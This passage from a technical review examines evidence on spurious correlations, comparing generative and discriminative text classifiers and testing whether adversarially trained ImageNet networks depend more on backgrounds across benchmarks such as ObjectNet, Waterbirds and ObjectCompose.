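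The first experiments used Gaussian data like those of Sagawa and colleagues, with one core feature, one spurious feature that agreed with the label 90% of the time, and some noise coordinates. A discriminative network with 17,410 parameters learned a nearly straight boundary that followed the core feature. A generative network with 18,440 parameters had lower accuracy overall and in the worst group. More data did not close the gap. A small discriminative Transformer and a small generative one differed in the same way.

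The particular density model may be responsible for this result, which Kasa and colleagues present as evidence about the generative objective itself. Given the label, their spurious feature has two peaks, a large one for the majority and a small one for the minority. The generative models fit a single bell curve to each coordinate, and the other coordinates carry no information about which peak an example belongs to. If the spurious feature is 1 or −1 with almost no noise, it should make the odds between the labels 9 to 1. A bell curve with the same mean and variance makes them about 85 to 1. A generative model that could represent both peaks would not make this error. The generative network's accuracy also fell almost to chance as the number of noise coordinates grew, which suggests a poor fit in general and not only a preference for the shortcut.

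The tests on real text do not have this limitation, because language models can represent distributions with many peaks. Kasa and colleagues had a language model rewrite film reviews in Gen Z slang or Shakespearean English, and paired slang with positive reviews and Shakespearean English with negative ones. They compared BERT, used as a discriminative classifier, with GPT-2, used as a generative one. When the pairing held in 90% of training examples, worst-group accuracy was about 27% for BERT and close to zero for GPT-2. The difference grew steadily as the pairing became stronger.

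Both models had an overall accuracy of about 90%. This must have been measured on data with the training mix of styles, because when styles are assigned at random, as in the group tests, a model that fails completely on one of four similar-sized groups cannot exceed about 75%. BERT misclassified nearly three-quarters of the worst group, even though it was pretrained and the rewriting was meant to leave the sentiment intact.

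BERT and GPT-2 differ in much more than their objective. Kasa and colleagues made a closer comparison on CivilComments, a large set of online comments labelled for toxicity and for the identities they mention. They also trained GPT-2 with the label placed after the comment, so that it predicts the label directly as the next word. The table gives worst-group accuracy. The first three model sizes started from random weights.

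| Model | 3.3M parameters | 30.3M | 120.4M | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 38.1% | 43.3% | 42.2% | 44.8% |
| GPT-2, label before the comment | 0% | 27.1% | 36.7% | 32.8% |
| GPT-2, label after the comment | 3.8% | 52.9% | 54.0% | 40.6% |

Moving the label to the end raised GPT-2's worst-group accuracy at every size, and the two larger models trained from scratch then did better than BERT. How a model produces a label therefore seems to matter more than whether it learned to generate text. Scoring the whole comment under each label may do worse because it adds up evidence from every word, including many that reflect the topic or the writer rather than the toxicity.

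The model with the zero in the table had probably learned nothing, so the zero is not evidence of a shortcut. Its accuracy was 88.6% and its weighted F1 score, another measure of accuracy, was 0.833. A model that labels every comment as non-toxic would get exactly these scores if 88.6% of the comments were non-toxic. The language experiments also used a single random seed, so differences of a few points may be noise.

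The larger models trained from scratch did not have lower worst-group accuracy than the smallest ones. This does not contradict the CelebA result, where larger models did worse only when the training loss gave extra weight to small groups. The text models were trained without this weighting, and Sagawa and colleagues found that such training gave poor worst-group accuracy at every model size.

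## Tests of adversarially trained image models

In the linear theory, training against ℓ2 attacks makes a model rely more on spurious features, while training against ℓ∞ attacks does so only if those features are large in scale. Moayeri and colleagues tested both predictions on networks that another team had trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The main set had twenty adversarially trained ResNets, covering two sizes (ResNet-18 and ResNet-50), both attack norms and five attack budgets per norm. The largest ℓ∞ budget allowed each pixel value to change by up to 8 steps out of 255. For comparison, they used a network of each size trained without attacks.

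### Results on six benchmarks

ObjectNet consists of photographs that people took of household objects in their own homes, with varied backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints, which breaks many of the correlations in ImageNet. ImageNet-C adds noise, blur and similar corruptions to ImageNet pictures, which degrades the object and the background alike. All the networks kept roughly the same fraction of their ImageNet accuracy on ImageNet-C, but the adversarially trained ones kept a smaller fraction on ObjectNet than the others did. Moayeri and colleagues conclude that adversarial training is particularly harmful when a distribution shift breaks spurious correlations.

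Two other benchmarks mark the relevant part of each picture. RIVAL10 outlines the objects in ten broad classes, and Salient ImageNet marks the core regions for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. One can add noise to either the marked region or the rest of the picture and compare the drops in accuracy, after adjusting for the network's general sensitivity to noise. On RIVAL10, networks trained with larger budgets were relatively less sensitive to noise on the object, for both norms. On Salient ImageNet, this held only for ℓ2.

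ImageNet-9 groups some ImageNet classes into nine categories and pastes objects onto new backgrounds, taken either from another picture of the same category or from a picture of a random category. The background gap is the difference in accuracy between these two versions. Nine of the ten ℓ2 networks had a larger gap than the standard network, but only five of the ten ℓ∞ networks did. As a share of accuracy on same-category backgrounds, the gap was 18.9% for the ResNet-50 with the largest ℓ2 budget and 9.7% for the standard ResNet-50.

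On Waterbirds, Moayeri and colleagues kept each network's features fixed and trained only a new final layer. They then compared accuracy on birds shown on their usual background with accuracy on birds shown on the other background. The gap was larger than the standard network's for all of the networks adversarially trained with ℓ2 attacks and 60% of those trained with ℓ∞ attacks. On both Waterbirds and ImageNet-9, the gap grew almost steadily with the attack budget.

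A wider ResNet-50 and five other architectures, including VGG and DenseNet, showed the same general pattern, though each of the five was tested at only one ℓ2 budget.

### A colour cue that helps under attack

Some researchers have argued that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they use spurious features. Moayeri and colleagues tested this by adding a spurious colour cue to CIFAR-10. They made most images from five of the classes redder and most images from the other five greener, by raising every pixel's red or green value by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then trained ResNet-18s without adversarial examples and attacked them on test images that had the same colour correlation.

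Networks trained with a stronger correlation were more accurate both on unmodified images and under attack. The difference in accuracy between the strongest and weakest correlations was up to four times as large under attack as on unmodified images. A brightness cue had a similar effect, as did real backgrounds in ImageNet-9. Fine-tuning and testing on same-category backgrounds instead of random ones nearly always improved accuracy more under attack than on unmodified images.

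These results show that a spurious feature can make a network harder to attack, so the general claim is false. But the colour cue shifts a whole channel by about 64 steps out of 255, eight times the largest ℓ∞ budget in the ImageNet tests, so an attack of that size could not reverse it. A faint tint might well have the opposite effect, so the result does not contradict the account based on "non-robust" features. Moayeri and colleagues call the example contrived and conclude only that some spurious correlations cause vulnerability while others reduce it. They showed the benefit only with the cue in place, and did not test attacks on images with the colours swapped.

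### Lower accuracy as an alternative explanation

Adversarial training also makes networks worse at ordinary recognition. ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet was 75.8% after standard training and 56.1% after adversarial training with the largest ℓ2 budget. A less accurate network might do disproportionately badly on unusual pictures even if it didn't rely more on backgrounds. Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge this problem, so they compare ratios of accuracies and use ImageNet-C as a control.

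Comparing ratios solves the problem only if weaker standard networks keep the same share of their ImageNet accuracy as stronger ones. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) tested 55 models, and its results suggest that they don't. On ObjectNet, a standard ResNet-50 kept 24% of its ImageNet accuracy, while a standard VGG13, an older and weaker network, kept 15%. The table compares standard networks with ℓ∞-trained ones of similar ImageNet accuracy.

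| Network | Training | ImageNet accuracy | ObjectNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13 | Standard | 69.6% | 10.4% |
| ResNet-101 | Adversarial | 70.4% | 11.8% |
| VGG19 | Standard | 72.2% | 13.4% |
| ResNet-152 | Adversarial | 72.4% | 13.0% |
| ResNet-50 | Standard | 75.9% | 17.9% |
| ViT-B | Standard | 75.8% | 13.2% |
| ConvNeXt-S | Adversarial | 76.1% | 15.8% |
| Swin-S | Adversarial | 75.8% | 15.3% |

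The adversarially trained ResNets did about as well on ObjectNet as standard VGG networks with the same ImageNet accuracy. The two newer architectures, ConvNeXt and Swin, scored two to three points below a standard ResNet-50 but above a standard ViT-B, an image Transformer. These comparisons across architectures are rough, but they suggest that lower accuracy could explain most of the ObjectNet result.

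ImageNet-C is also a doubtful control. Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to small changes in pixels, which may help it cope with noise and blur. On the same benchmark's measure of resistance to corruption, where higher is better, the adversarially trained ResNet-101 scored 20.6 and the equally accurate VGG13 scored 6.0. A steady ratio on ImageNet-C could therefore result from both a general loss of ability and a specific gain in resistance to corruption.

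The ℓ2 networks depended more on backgrounds than the ℓ∞ networks, and this difference is harder to explain by accuracy. For each budget, the ℓ2 network and its ℓ∞ counterpart had roughly the same ImageNet accuracy (56.1% for ℓ2 and 54.5% for ℓ∞ with ResNet-50 at the largest budgets). The difference in background dependence is the part of the evidence that best fits the linear theory.

Lower accuracy could also cause reliance on backgrounds. If adversarial training discards fine details that help identify an object, the network's core features become noisier, and in the linear model this shifts weight to the spurious feature. Moayeri and colleagues' theorem does not cover this mechanism because its core features have no noise.

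### Gaps between the theory and the tests

The theorem concerns adversarial training on the data that contain the spurious correlation. In the Waterbirds test, adversarial training used ImageNet, and the final layer was apparently trained on Waterbirds without attacks, so ordinary training determined how much weight the background received. The result shows that adversarial training produces features that encourage reliance on backgrounds, which the theorem does not predict.

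The same issue affects the explanation for the ℓ∞ results. These networks became less sensitive to the object on RIVAL10 but not on Salient ImageNet. Moayeri and colleagues conjecture that spurious features have a larger scale in RIVAL10. With ten very different classes, an attacker would have to change a background a lot before it suggested the wrong class, while with 1,000 classes a small change could be enough. They did not measure the scale of these features. The networks tested on both benchmarks were also adversarially trained on the same ImageNet data, with only the final layer refitted for RIVAL10. The scale of the features during adversarial training was therefore the same, so the theorem alone cannot explain the difference.

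Some networks adversarially trained with ℓ∞ perturbations had smaller background gaps than standard ones. Moayeri and colleagues note that a less accurate network has less accuracy to lose, which may explain some cases. The linear model can account for the others if the core feature is noisy, but nobody has shown that this happens in the networks.

### Later tests with edited backgrounds

Newer image generators can replace a photograph's background without visibly cutting and pasting the object. *ImageNet-E* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used one to edit photographs of animals. Random backgrounds lowered accuracy by 13.3 points for a standard ResNet-50 (from 92.7%) and by 15.3 points for an adversarially trained one (from 82.0%). More complex backgrounds lowered it by nearly equal amounts, 13.4 and 13.6 points. With simpler backgrounds, the adversarially trained network lost less, 4.8 points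 compared with 7.3. The loss of accuracy generally grew with the ℓ2 budget used in adversarial training.

Rotating the object lowered the standard network's accuracy by 25.1 points and the adversarially trained network's by 32.0. The gap between the two networks was larger than for any of the three background changes above. This makes the ObjectNet result even harder to interpret, because ObjectNet changes rotation and viewpoint as well as background.

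*ObjectCompose* (Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues, 2024) provides stronger evidence about backgrounds. It kept the object in each photograph and generated a new background around it. Some backgrounds followed a caption of the original photograph, while others were brightly coloured or heavily textured. The table gives the results for ResNet-50.

| Training | Original | Caption-based background | Coloured background | Share of accuracy lost to colour |
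|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.5% | 93.9% | 88.2% | 10% |
| ℓ∞, smallest budget | 95.2% | 87.9% | 70.8% | 26% |
| ℓ2, smallest budget | 94.3% | 86.6% | 67.2% | 29% |
| ℓ∞, largest budget | 72.4% | 67.9% | 39.5% | 45% |
| ℓ2, largest budget | 70.8% | 65.7% | 34.2% | 52% |

Even the smallest budgets greatly increased the accuracy lost to coloured backgrounds, though they lowered accuracy on the original images by only three or four points. The difference between norms also reappears. Malik and colleagues tested three sizes of ResNet with four budgets per norm. In all twelve pairs, the ℓ2 network lost a larger share of its accuracy than the ℓ∞ network to both coloured and textured backgrounds. Malik and colleagues do not point out this pattern, but it supports the prediction that the norm matters.

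These figures are limited evidence about spurious correlations, for two reasons. First, a network can be this sensitive without adversarial training. The accuracy of a standard ViT-T, a small Transformer, fell from 95.5% to 67.1% on coloured backgrounds, about as far as that of the ResNet-50s with the smallest budgets. Second, a bright, uniform background is unlike almost anything in ImageNet, so a network could fail on it because the picture is strange, even if it had never used the usual background as evidence. Caption-based backgrounds are more natural, and they reduced every network's accuracy much less.

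### Spurious features without the object

*Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) tests reliance more directly, using real photographs that contain a class's spurious feature but not the object itself, such as a bird feeder with no hummingbird. For each of 100 classes, the test measures how well a network's predicted probability for the class separates these photographs from pictures of the object. A perfect score is 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Two adversarially trained ResNet-50s averaged 0.63 and 0.65, compared with 0.85 for a standard ResNet-50.

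This fits Moayeri and colleagues' conclusion, but the test is biased against adversarially trained networks. The researchers found the spurious features by inspecting one of the two adversarially trained networks, and used the same network to help choose the photographs. The other did almost as badly, so this selection probably does not explain the whole difference. Lower accuracy might, since the adversarially trained networks classified about 57% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 81% for the standard one. A standard ResNet-101 also scored only 0.75, even though it was more accurate than the standard ResNet-50.

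### Features that adversarial training suppresses

Adversarial training appears to reduce reliance on texture. In Stylized-ImageNet, an algorithm repaints each picture in another style, so the texture no longer indicates the class. In the benchmark of 55 models, adversarial training raised accuracy on these pictures from 7.4% to 13.2% for ResNet-50 and from 10.9% to 22.2% for ViT-B. ViT-B's accuracy on ObjectNet fell only slightly, from 13.2% to 12.7%. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* suggests that adversarial examples act as extra training data for this architecture, which has few built-in assumptions about images.

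It would fit the linear theory for adversarially trained models to rely less on texture and more on backgrounds if textures are small in scale and backgrounds are large, but these studies did not measure the scale of either.

*Corner Cases* (2025) cites Moayeri and colleagues' conclusion alongside the finding that training data affect reliance on spurious features more than the training method does. *Spurious Features Everywhere* similarly attributes the problem mainly to the ImageNet training set, because features found with an adversarially trained network also misled standard networks.

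The evidence that adversarially trained networks handle changed backgrounds worse than standard networks is now fairly broad, and two separate sets of tests have found a larger effect for ℓ2 training than for ℓ∞. The cause is much less certain. A direct test would add a background cue of varying size to the training images, train networks on them with each attack norm, and compare these networks with standard ones of equal accuracy. If the linear theory is right, the size of the cue should matter far more for ℓ∞ training than for ℓ2.
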